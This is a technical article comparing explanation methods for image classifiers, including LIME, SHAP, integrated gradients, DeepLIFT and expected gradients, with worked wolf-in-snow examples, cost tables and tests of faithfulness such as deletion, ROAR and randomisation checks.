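The approach needs a generator trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. David and colleagues switched to faces after failing to get good completions for ImageNet, where most available generators required a label as input. Even for faces, the diverse encoder produced blurry images with little variety, so they went back to random starting points.

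Diffusion models, a newer type of generator that forms an image by gradually removing noise, can fill gaps in a much wider range of photos. Better image quality fixes visible seams and odd combinations, but it doesn't change what the explanation measures. A generator that has learned which backgrounds go with which animals will restore the snow more convincingly than an off-white patch does.

### Baselines for integrated gradients

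Integrated gradients gives zero to a pixel that already has the baseline's value, however much that pixel matters. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a snow pixel might be 0.95 and a fur pixel 0.10. If the score rises at a constant rate of 1 with the brightness of each, the snow pixel gets 0.95 and the fur pixel 0.10 with a black baseline, but −0.05 and −0.90 with a white one.

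| Baseline | Snow pixel | Fur pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Mid-grey | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| White | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The snow dominates the explanation with a black baseline and almost vanishes from it with a white one, as it did with the off-white fill. A black baseline therefore gives dark objects little attribution, as gradient times input does.

The path from the baseline to the photo also matters. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that integrated gradients with a black baseline uses darker versions of the whole photo, while Shapley values with the same baseline require mixtures of intact and black pixels. They consider the mixtures less realistic. Integrated gradients therefore has an advantage over SHAP in this respect, although the darkest images on its path are also unusual.

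To avoid depending on one colour, a user might average many photos into a single baseline picture. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows that, unless the model is linear, the Shapley values for this averaged baseline generally differ from the average of the Shapley values for the separate baselines. To see the difference for the three-region photo, suppose one baseline photo has a wolf's head and no snow and scores 0.2, while another has snow and no head and scores 0.4.

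| Procedure | Starting score | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain against each photo, then average | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Average the photos, then explain | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP give the same numbers here. The averaged picture shows half a head in half-faded snow, which resembles neither photo, and its score isn't the average of their scores. Averaging the explanations is therefore better for comparing the photo with a typical one, but using ten baselines takes ten times as many gradient computations as using one.

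### Leaving patches out altogether

A vision transformer can work without a fill because it can process any number of patch tokens. A user can drop the tokens of the hidden patches, and each remaining token still contains information about its position. However, the network's scores for partial photos may still be unreliable if it always received every patch during training.

A network that regularly sees images with missing parts during training can learn to treat a particular fill as "unknown" instead of as a grey or black object. Covert and colleagues describe this option and two related ones. Developers can train a second network to predict the original's output from partial inputs, or train a separate network for every possible set of visible parts. With the last option, the explanation would rely on predictions from networks other than the one being explained.

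A second network trained to imitate the original classifier is more practical, but it approximates the conditional function. When given only a wolf's head, it learns to return the classifier's average score for photos that contain such a head. If most of those photos also contain snow, it returns a high score even when the original classifier would give the head alone a low score.

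## Whether gradients give a different explanation or the same one at lower cost

On the three-region photo, methods that hide regions and methods that use gradients agreed twice. LIME with a very narrow kernel matched the plain gradient, at 0.5 for the head (H) and 0.7 for the snow (S), and SHAP matched integrated gradients, at 0.3 for H and 0.5 for S. If the two kinds of method always agreed, gradients would give the same explanation with less computation. Several papers prove or test such links, but each link depends on conditions that photo classifiers only partly meet.

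### SmoothGrad and a LIME without masks

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad gives the same result as a variant of LIME they call C-LIME, for continuous LIME. C-LIME adds random noise to every feature instead of hiding some of them, runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It has no proximity kernel, because the noise already keeps most copies close to the input, and no penalty on the weights. If both methods use Gaussian noise with the same spread $\sigma$, their scores for feature $i$ approach the same value as the number of copies grows:

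$$\frac{\text{cov}\bigl(f(a),\, a_i\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $a$ is a noisy copy of the input and $a_i$ is its $i$-th feature. For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slope of a regression line. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which rewrites an average gradient under Gaussian noise as a covariance. With either method, adding noise to the visibility of the three regions gives 0.5 for the head and 0.7 for the snow.

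In this case, gradients give the same explanation with far less computation, because SmoothGrad needs fewer copies of the image than C-LIME. Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds on the number of copies needed, which grow logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. A linear fit with 150,000 pixel weights has no unique solution with fewer than 150,000 copies, whereas SmoothGrad rarely uses more than 50.

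The theorem doesn't cover the version of LIME that people use on photos, which hides whole superpixels and weights the altered copies of the image with a kernel. The theorem also requires a model with useful gradients. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 when a feature crosses a threshold, as in a decision tree, the gradient is zero on both sides, so SmoothGrad returns zero, while C-LIME still fits a slope across the jump.

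### LIME's patches and integrated gradients

For LIME with masks, the closest relative is integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if the classifier is linear, with a weight $\lambda_u$ for each pixel $u$, LIME's weight for superpixel $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $x_u$ is a pixel's value in the photo and $\bar{x}_u$ is its value in the fill. This is exactly what integrated gradients gives when its baseline is the filled picture and the user adds up the attributions within each superpixel. The kernel width drops out.

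For non-linear networks, the evidence is experimental. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's five strongest superpixels with the five strongest from integrated gradients, using 1,000 images for each network. On small images, the overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On ImageNet photos, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05, so the methods clearly agree more than they would by chance. But an index of 0.35 means that only two or three of the five superpixels match, and the network with the 0.99 overlap labelled just 35% of its images correctly.

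LIME used 1,000 runs of the network per photo, and integrated gradients used 20 gradient computations. Integrated gradients is therefore a much faster way to get a rough idea of which areas LIME would highlight, but it won't give the same five patches. The researchers didn't test which method's list explained the prediction better when the two differed.

### Why SHAP matched integrated gradients

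SHAP and integrated gradients agree on the three-region photo because of the form of its formula. If $k$ regions fade in together from 0 to 1, the gradient of their product with respect to each region is $\alpha^{k-1}$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, and its average over the path is $1/k$. The Shapley value also splits the product evenly, so both methods give each region $1/k$. The same holds for any sum of such products, as long as no region is raised to a power.

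Now replace $HS$ with $HS^2$:

$$f_2(H, B, S) = 0.1 + 0.1H + 0.3S + 0.4HS^2$$

Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, all eight masks keep their scores. LIME, SHAP and Anchors see only those scores, so their explanations can't change. Integrated gradients also uses the partly faded pictures in between:

$$\text{IG}_H = \int_0^1 (0.1 + 0.4\alpha^2)\,d\alpha \approx 0.233, \qquad \text{IG}_S = \int_0^1 (0.3 + 0.8\alpha^2)\,d\alpha \approx 0.567$$

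| Method | Original formula: H, S | With $HS^2$: H, S |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 1.1 |
| SHAP | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.233, 0.567 |
| Anchors | head and snow | head and snow |

The two classifiers differ when the head is fully visible and the snow has faded halfway. The original scores 0.55 and labels the image "wolf", while the new one scores 0.45 and doesn't. An explanation should reflect this difference for someone who wants to know how thin snow or haze affects the classifier, but it doesn't need to for someone who only wants to know whether the classifier relies on snow at all.

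### The Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated gradients is a kind of Shapley value. Suppose each region fades in over $n$ equal steps, and each step counts as a separate player. The steps arrive in random order, each gets credit for the change it causes, and a region's attribution is the sum of its steps' credits. For the photo with $HS^2$, the results are as follows.

| Steps per region | H | S |
|---|---|---|
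| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.240 | 0.560 |
| No limit | 0.233 | 0.567 |

Revealing each region in a single step gives the ordinary Shapley values. With many small steps per region, and the steps for all regions in random order, the regions stay about equally visible throughout, so the image fades in almost along the straight path that integrated gradients uses. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) describes the limit as the number of steps grows, for functions that satisfy some basic regularity conditions. This limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for games with infinitely many tiny players. Economists used it to divide the cost of a project among its participants, and Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that integrated gradients is the same method.

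*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists four axioms that integrated gradients and SHAP with a single baseline both satisfy. The Shapley value also satisfies demand monotonicity, meaning that if a feature can only raise the output, increasing it must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients instead satisfies proportionality, meaning that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value.

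Integrated gradients can change abruptly where SHAP would not, as the earlier function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows. Let $x_2$ be 3 and the baseline zero. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit when it is 2.9, but none when it is 3.1, because $x_2$ is then the smaller number. The Shapley value of $x_1$ only moves from 1.45 to 1.5. The same problem can occur in networks that take maxima or minima.

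The link to economics is also looser than it first appeared, because a patch of a photo can lower a score, whereas nobody's share is negative in cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) objects that the 2004 theorem about path methods assumes non-negative shares, so it doesn't apply to networks without further work. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* acknowledges the difficulty and characterises the method in the machine-learning setting. The dispute affects the claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties, but not the numbers it computes.

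### Eight methods as one kind of approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fit eight methods into one scheme. Each method finds the linear model $g$ that best imitates the classifier $f$ on altered copies of the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The random change $\xi$ is drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, which defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. Perturbation methods compute this mismatch from the two models' scores, while gradient-based methods use their gradients. A linear $g$ has the same gradient everywhere, so its best match to the varying gradients of $f$ is their average. SmoothGrad fits the scheme because it computes such an average.

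| Method | Altered copies | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Added noise | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Added noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Added noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input faded by a random amount | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Fading that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| LIME | Masks, with LIME's kernel | Scores |
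| KernelSHAP | Masks, with the Shapley kernel | Scores |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Scores |

Whether a method uses gradients or scores matters less than which copies of the input it uses. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a small neural network that estimated life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations. Integrated gradients and gradient times input resembled LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion more than they resembled the plain gradient. The three-region photo with $HS^2$ also fits this pattern. C-LIME never uses a gradient, but it would detect the change because its noise produces partly faded regions.

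They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However closely a simple model matches the classifier in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the best simple model's largest error over all inputs. For the three-region photo, every linear surrogate differs from the true score by at least 0.1 on at least one of the eight masks. LIME's narrow fit is exact for the full photo but off by 0.4 on the all-grey picture.

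The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may contain inputs nobody cares about. An experiment on the life-expectancy data suggests that the theorem also matters in practice. When the researchers set the features that a method ranked lowest to zero, the group containing LIME and integrated gradients identified unimportant features best. When they added noise to those features instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They tested only tabular data, so the size of the effect on photos is unknown.

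Han and colleagues advise choosing a method that would recover the classifier's weights if the classifier were linear. For continuous inputs such as pixel values, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this criterion, while LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the input. The criterion is debatable for photos, because a user who asks how much the snow contributed wants the weight multiplied by the input. When the photo is divided into regions that are either visible or hidden, the inputs are yes-or-no features, for which Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion and consider the gradient-based methods invalid.

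Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit the scheme. Grad-CAM matched the plain gradient on the three-region photo only because each region in the example had its own feature map, which isn't the case in a real network.

### DeepLIFT

Some methods aim for SHAP values but use the network's layers to get them quickly. DeepLIFT is the oldest of these. With its Rescale rule, it works as follows:

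1. **Compare.** Run the network on the photo and on a reference image, and record how much each unit's activity differs.
2. **Linear steps.** Where a unit adds up weighted inputs, use the weights as multipliers.
3. **Non-linear steps.** For a ReLU, divide the difference in its output by the difference in its input. If the input rises from −1 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 2 and the multiplier is 2/3.
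4. **Chain.** Going backwards from the label's score, multiply the multipliers along each route to a pixel and add up the routes.
5. **Attribute.** Multiply each pixel's total by the difference between its value in the photo and in the reference.

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares a multiplier to a partial derivative taken over a finite difference. If the user moves from the reference to the photo in many small steps and applies the Rescale rule at each one, the multipliers become ordinary gradients. This is why, as Sarpong and Commey note, the rule approaches integrated gradients as the steps get smaller.

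*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) relates the Rescale rule to SHAP. The ReLU has only one input, so that input's Shapley value is the entire change in the output, which the rule computes exactly. The rule then divides that change among the features in proportion to their weighted differences, which is an approximation. A second rule, RevealCancel, first separates the features that raise the ReLU's input from those that lower it. It computes Shapley values for these two groups as if they were two players, then divides each group's share proportionally among its features.

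A hypothetical unit computes $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 2c)$. Each feature is 0 in the reference and 1 in the photo, so the unit's output rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 |

All three rows add up to 1, so checking completeness can't show which is closest to the Shapley values. RevealCancel does better because it takes into account that $c$ can lower the output only if $a$ or $b$ has raised it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* points out that the features could be split into more than two groups, but the amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of groups.

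### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the reference represents the average input, the features are independent, and the network is linear. Independence makes it possible to fill in missing features without checking whether they fit the known ones. Linearity makes the output for the average input equal to the average output. But neighbouring pixels in photos are strongly related, and image networks are far from linear.

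Their method, Deep SHAP, keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but uses Shapley values to derive the multipliers. For each small component of the network, it computes the inputs' exact Shapley values and divides each value by that input's difference from its average. This is easy for linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several numbers. The second-largest number can get credit even though max pooling discards it, like the second-best man in the earlier prize-money problem. Deep SHAP then chains the multipliers from layer to layer, as DeepLIFT does.

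Combining the exact Shapley values for each component doesn't guarantee exact values for the whole network. In the earlier example of two networks with identical outputs, the true Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both, but the Rescale rule gives 2 and −1 for one of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classifies both DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP as biased estimators. KernelSHAP's error shrinks with more runs of the model, but more computing time doesn't remove the bias in DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP.

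The same paper describes two alternatives for deep networks. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation passes uncertainty about the missing features through the layers and had lower bias than DeepLIFT in one study. Shapley Explanation Networks build Shapley values into the network's design. DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP support more types of layer than either alternative.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, averages integrated gradients over many baselines:

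$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The method draws a background photo $x'$ from a collection $D$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path from $x'$ to the photo being explained. It computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between the two photos, and averages over many draws, so it doesn't have to follow the whole path from each baseline. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the method and also used it during training to push networks towards explanations with desired properties. An average is convenient for this because each training step can estimate it from a small batch.

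Attributions from a single draw don't satisfy completeness. With an all-grey background and the original three-region formula, $\alpha = 0.2$ gives 0.18 for the head and 0.38 for the snow, while $\alpha = 0.8$ gives 0.42 and 0.62. Averaging the two draws gives the correct values, 0.3 for the head and 0.5 for the snow.

Expected gradients approximates interventional SHAP values if the network is close to linear between each background photo and the photo being explained. It also matches them if the score is a sum of products like the original three-region formula. To match conditional SHAP values, the features must also be independent. With $HS^2$ in the formula and a grey background, the score assigned to the head settles at 0.233 instead of the SHAP value of 0.3, however many draws the user makes, because expected gradients converges to an average of Aumann–Shapley values.

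### Cost and access

The table gives typical requirements for one photo. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass as well as a run of the network, so it takes longer than a run alone.

| Method | Computation | Access needed | Needs gradients | Resolution | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1,000 to 10,000 runs | Scores | No | Superpixels | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Thousands of runs | Scores | No | Superpixels | Yes, unless it uses every mask |
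| Anchors | No fixed number of runs | Labels | No | Superpixels | Yes |
| Plain gradient | 1 gradient | Weights | Yes | Pixels | No |
| SmoothGrad | 20 to 50 gradients | Weights | Yes | Pixels | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | Weights | Yes | Pixels | No |
| Expected gradients | 1 gradient per draw | Weights | Yes | Pixels | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | 2 runs, 1 backward pass | Weights, and a rule for each layer | No, uses differences | Pixels | No |
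| Deep SHAP | As DeepLIFT, for each background photo | Weights, and a rule for each layer | No, uses differences | Pixels | Only in the choice of background |
| Grad-CAM | 1 run, 1 partial backward pass | A late layer | Yes, after that layer | Often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells | No |

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used 5,000 altered copies for LIME, 50 steps for integrated gradients and 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, all typical of current practice. Combining gradient methods can eliminate their computational advantage. Their smoothed version of integrated gradients averages over 50 noisy copies with 50 steps each, so it requires 2,500 gradients.

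Recent timings for images are scarce. Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero (2026), in *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*, measured 0.110 seconds per image for SHAP and 0.005 seconds for integrated gradients, a factor of 22. Their network had only 26 hidden units and classified chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, so the ratio may be quite different for a large network. Yu and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 61 seconds per photo for Anchors. In 2016, LIME took ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction, but that figure is now only of historical interest.

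A difference of a few seconds per photo matters when there are a million photos to explain. To reduce the computation, Mikriukov and colleagues propose first estimating how uncertain the model is because it has seen too little similar data. When uncertainty is high, they either skip the explanation or choose a more thorough method. Estimating uncertainty took 50 model runs, 1% of LIME's 5,000, so skipping the most uncertain half of the cases cut the total to 51% of the runs needed to explain every case with LIME. With integrated gradients at 50 steps, the estimate would take about as many runs as the explanation, and the saving would disappear.

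### Models that leave no choice

Gradient-based explanations do not work for tree ensembles. Garreau and Mardaoui note that, for random forests, integrated gradients gives zero to every superpixel. TreeSHAP is the natural choice when the trees are available, and LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors work whether or not they are.

Gradients can also be of little use in some networks. Enaieh and colleagues studied max-plus networks, which replace multiplication and addition with addition and maximum. A single unit then determines the output, so most pixels have a gradient of zero. The researchers turned pixels grey, starting with those an explanation ranked highest, and averaged the network's remaining confidence. An average near 0.5 meant the explanation had found the pixels the network needed, and one near 0.8 meant it was useless. SHAP scored 0.559 and integrated gradients 0.736. Both methods had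 worked well on an ordinary network.

Suppose a pipeline first picks the box most likely to contain an animal, then classifies only the picture inside it. The choice of box changes in jumps, so the classifier's gradients can't show how the snow outside the box affected that choice. Masking parts of the original photo captures the effect of both steps. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, the Rescale rule can pass attributions through the whole pipeline if every step is a linear model, a set of trees or a deep network. The user then needs access to every step.

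Many commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts a photo and returns an answer. Without the weights, users can't compute gradients, Grad-CAM or Deep SHAP. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of models that judge whether images are authentic, added LIME to its methods partly because LIME needs neither gradients nor internal components. If the interface returns a label without a score, LIME and SHAP can use only ones and zeros, while Anchors needs only the label. All three methods also require a separate request for each altered copy of the photo, and the provider may charge for these requests or limit them.

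Users of such an interface can still get a gradient-like explanation. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a linear fit to the model's outputs on noisy copies of an image estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad. Varying the visibility of 50 superpixels this way takes at least 51 requests, and a stable result takes more.

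## Whether the explanations show what the model used

A heat map that highlights the snow in an image can look convincing and still be wrong about what the classifier used. Some critics argue that nobody making an important decision should rely on explanations made after a model is trained.

### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the best-known of these critics, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should from the start use models that people can read. If an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, it would be the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation of a black box is therefore wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which tenth of cases it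 gets wrong.

Two models can also agree on nearly every output while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a system that doesn't use it. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. LIME's stable list of features for an imitation of COMPAS also included race. The same objection applies if anyone takes that list to describe COMPAS itself.

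Cynthia Rudin argues that a saliency map shows where in an image the network found relevant information, but not how it used that information. She prints two maps for a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, so readers can't make this comparison.

The argument about 90% agreement works best against a surrogate for the whole model. LIME is meant to match the classifier only near one photo, and a SHAP value is an average effect, which can be correct without being a full description. But Rudin is right that users can't tell from an explanation whether it is a bad one. Her alternative works best for tabular data. She reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information.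 For photos, she accepts that deep networks perform much better and argues that developers can make them somewhat more readable without losing accuracy. That doesn't help someone who has to check an existing photo classifier.

### Two classifiers with the same attributions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a similar doubt. Its theorems apply to any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, and assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

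The three-region photo shows how this can happen. Take the original formula and add a term that depends only on how visible the snow is:

$$f_3(H, B, S) = 0.1 + 0.1H + 0.3S + 0.4HS + S(1 - S)$$

The new term is 0 both when the snow is fully hidden and when it is fully visible, so all eight masks keep their scores. Only the snow affects the term, and the term is the same for the grey picture and the photo, so by completeness the snow's attribution for this term is 0. By linearity, adding the term to the formula leaves every attribution unchanged.

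| | Original formula | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the full photo | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score with the snow faded by a tenth | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SHAP values for H, B, S | 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.3, 0, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients for H, B, S | 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.3, 0, 0.5 |
| Plain gradient for the snow | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly thinner snow would lower the "wolf" score. Both classifiers have the same SHAP values, so any rule for reading the answer from those values gives the same answer for both. It is therefore right about one and wrong about the other, which is no better on average than tossing a coin. The same reasoning applies to integrated gradients. That method does use the partly faded pictures, but it averages over the whole path, so the rise and fall in the score cancel out.

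The theorems don't apply to the plain gradient because it lacks completeness. Here it gives the right direction for a small change but would mislead someone who wanted to know about a large one. With the extra term in place, the gradient is −0.3, which suggests that removing the snow would raise the score, but removing it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2.

The theorems show that such pairs of models exist, but not how often training produces them, so they rule out a guarantee without proving that SHAP usually fails. Whether they apply also depends on the question being asked. Both classifiers' outputs fall to 0.2 when grey covers the snow, and SHAP summarises comparisons of that sort correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then run the model repeatedly to address it directly, which can work better than a complex attribution method. For the wolf classifier,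 users could replace the snow with grass in 100 photos and count how many labels change.

### Whether an explanation can overturn a decision

Even a faithful explanation may not show that a particular decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines this problem for people who want to challenge an algorithm's decision about them. In one example, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. The applicant reasonably expects the opposite and takes LIME's result as proof of an error.

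A conflict between an explanation and an applicant's expectation does not prove that the model's decision is wrong. If the expectation is correct and LIME's surrogate fits closely enough, the model's probability must be wrong for some input near the applicant, but the applicant's own probability and decision may still be right. Anchors can establish slightly more. Suppose an anchor guarantees rejection in all but a share $\delta$ of nearby cases, while a correct human rule calls for approval. If more than a share $\delta$ of the nearby cases meet both rules, the model must decide at least one of them wrongly, though not necessarily the applicant's.

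Freiesleben and colleagues assess Shapley values only in a footnote, which covers a variant that compares an applicant's input with cases that received a different decision. They object that this variant relies heavily on predictions for inputs far from the applicant's, so it can't reliably reveal even an inaccuracy nearby. They recommend other evidence for overturning a decision: equally good models whose predictions for the applicant differ, incorrect data, or relevant facts that the model wasn't given.

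The husky study shows that a classifier can rely on a bad reason and still give the right label. LIME highlighted the snow, which gave students grounds to distrust the classifier, yet eight of the ten labels they saw were correct. An explanation can justify a closer look at a photo, but someone has to look at the animal to check whether the label is correct.

### Defining faithfulness

Testing faithfulness requires a measurable definition of it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two. An explanation system is consistent if the model gives the same label to all inputs that get the same explanation. It is sufficient if, when one input's explanation also holds for other inputs, the model gives them all the same label. For example, if "contains a zebra" explains why the model labelled one photo "savannah", sufficiency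 requires the model to give every photo with a zebra that label.

An anchor's precision is exactly its sufficiency. SHAP is perfectly consistent, meaning that two photos with identical SHAP explanations have the same score, because the base value and the weights add up to that score. LIME and plain gradients don't guarantee this. For example, adding 0.2 to every score changes the output but not the gradient.

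Perfect consistency is easy to achieve, however, because an explanation that merely repeated the label would be perfectly consistent. Consistency is also hard to measure for photos, because almost every heat map is unique and there are no identical pairs to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify a system's faithfulness from samples unless many inputs share one explanation. They also point out that measured faithfulness depends on which inputs occur in practice. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser that ignores marsupials may be adequate in North America but poor in Australia.

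### Deletion and insertion

Most tests on images hide the parts of the photo that an explanation ranks highest and record how the model's score changes. *RISE* (2018) introduced the two most common versions, deletion and insertion, together with a new explanation method. *RISE* argues that these tests should leave out human judges, because people can't tell whether an explanation shows the true cause of a decision.

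Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the photo and adds up the masks, each weighted by the score it produced. A pixel's value is the average score of the copies in which it is visible. Over all eight masks of the three-region photo, this gives 0.55 for the head, 0.40 for the body and 0.65 for the snow. Subtracting the average score over all eight masks, which is also 0.40, leaves 0.15, 0 and 0.25. These are half the weights LIME gives when all masks count equally.

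In the deletion test, the user hides pixels in order of importance, plots the score against the share of the photo hidden, and measures the area under the curve. A small area means the score fell quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and reveals the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapted both measures to models that draw boxes around objects.

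When grey replaces the hidden regions, hiding the snow first lowers the three-region photo's score from 0.9 to 0.2, while hiding the head first lowers it to 0.4. The table gives the area under the curve for three possible rankings of the regions, calculated by joining each curve's points with straight lines.

| Ranking | Deletion, grey (lower is better) | Insertion, grey (higher is better) | Deletion, fill that looks like snow (lower is better) |
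|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, head, body | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Head, snow, body | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Body, head, snow | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

When the fill is grey, the ranking that starts with the snow scores best on both tests. When the fill is one that the classifier classifies as snow, the ranking that starts with the head scores best, and the one that starts with the snow does as badly as the one that starts with the body. SHAP ranks the snow first when it uses grey and the head first when it uses the other fill, so each version of SHAP scores best when the test uses the same fill. The test then repeats the comparison used to build the explanation. A black fill similarly favours integrated gradients with a black baseline.

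Deletion also checks only the order of the parts, so it can miss an error in the size of an attribution. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and the plain gradient all rank the snow first, the head second and the body last, so all four score 0.27, even though their attributions for the snow range from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Retraining the classifier

A score can fall because the hidden pixels mattered or because the network was never trained on photos with grey holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test photo with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered photos and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on photos with holes, any loss of accuracy should come from the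 missing information.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network retrained after the random removal of 90% of the pixels still labelled about 64% of the photos correctly, compared with about 77% for intact photos. Much of the accuracy drop in deletion tests without retraining therefore came from showing the network unfamiliar images, rather than from lost information. Removing pixels in the order given by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no faster than removing them at random. SmoothGrad did no better, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better.

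ROAR trains a new network on the altered images, so it measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain. This is close to what a conditional value function measures, but Rudin's question is about what one existing network uses. Suppose every wolf in a collection stands in snow and the original classifier relies on the snow. After the test removes the snow, a new network can learn to recognise the wolves' heads and still be accurate. ROAR would then rate the snow as unimportant and give a low score to an explanation that correctly identified it.

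Removing pixels can also reveal the label. If an explanation outlines the animal precisely, removing those pixels leaves an animal-shaped gap from which a new network can learn the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that such leaks strongly affect the results. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each missing pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours so that the gap is harder to detect. It needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation, and its rankings of methods agree more closely between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

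### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

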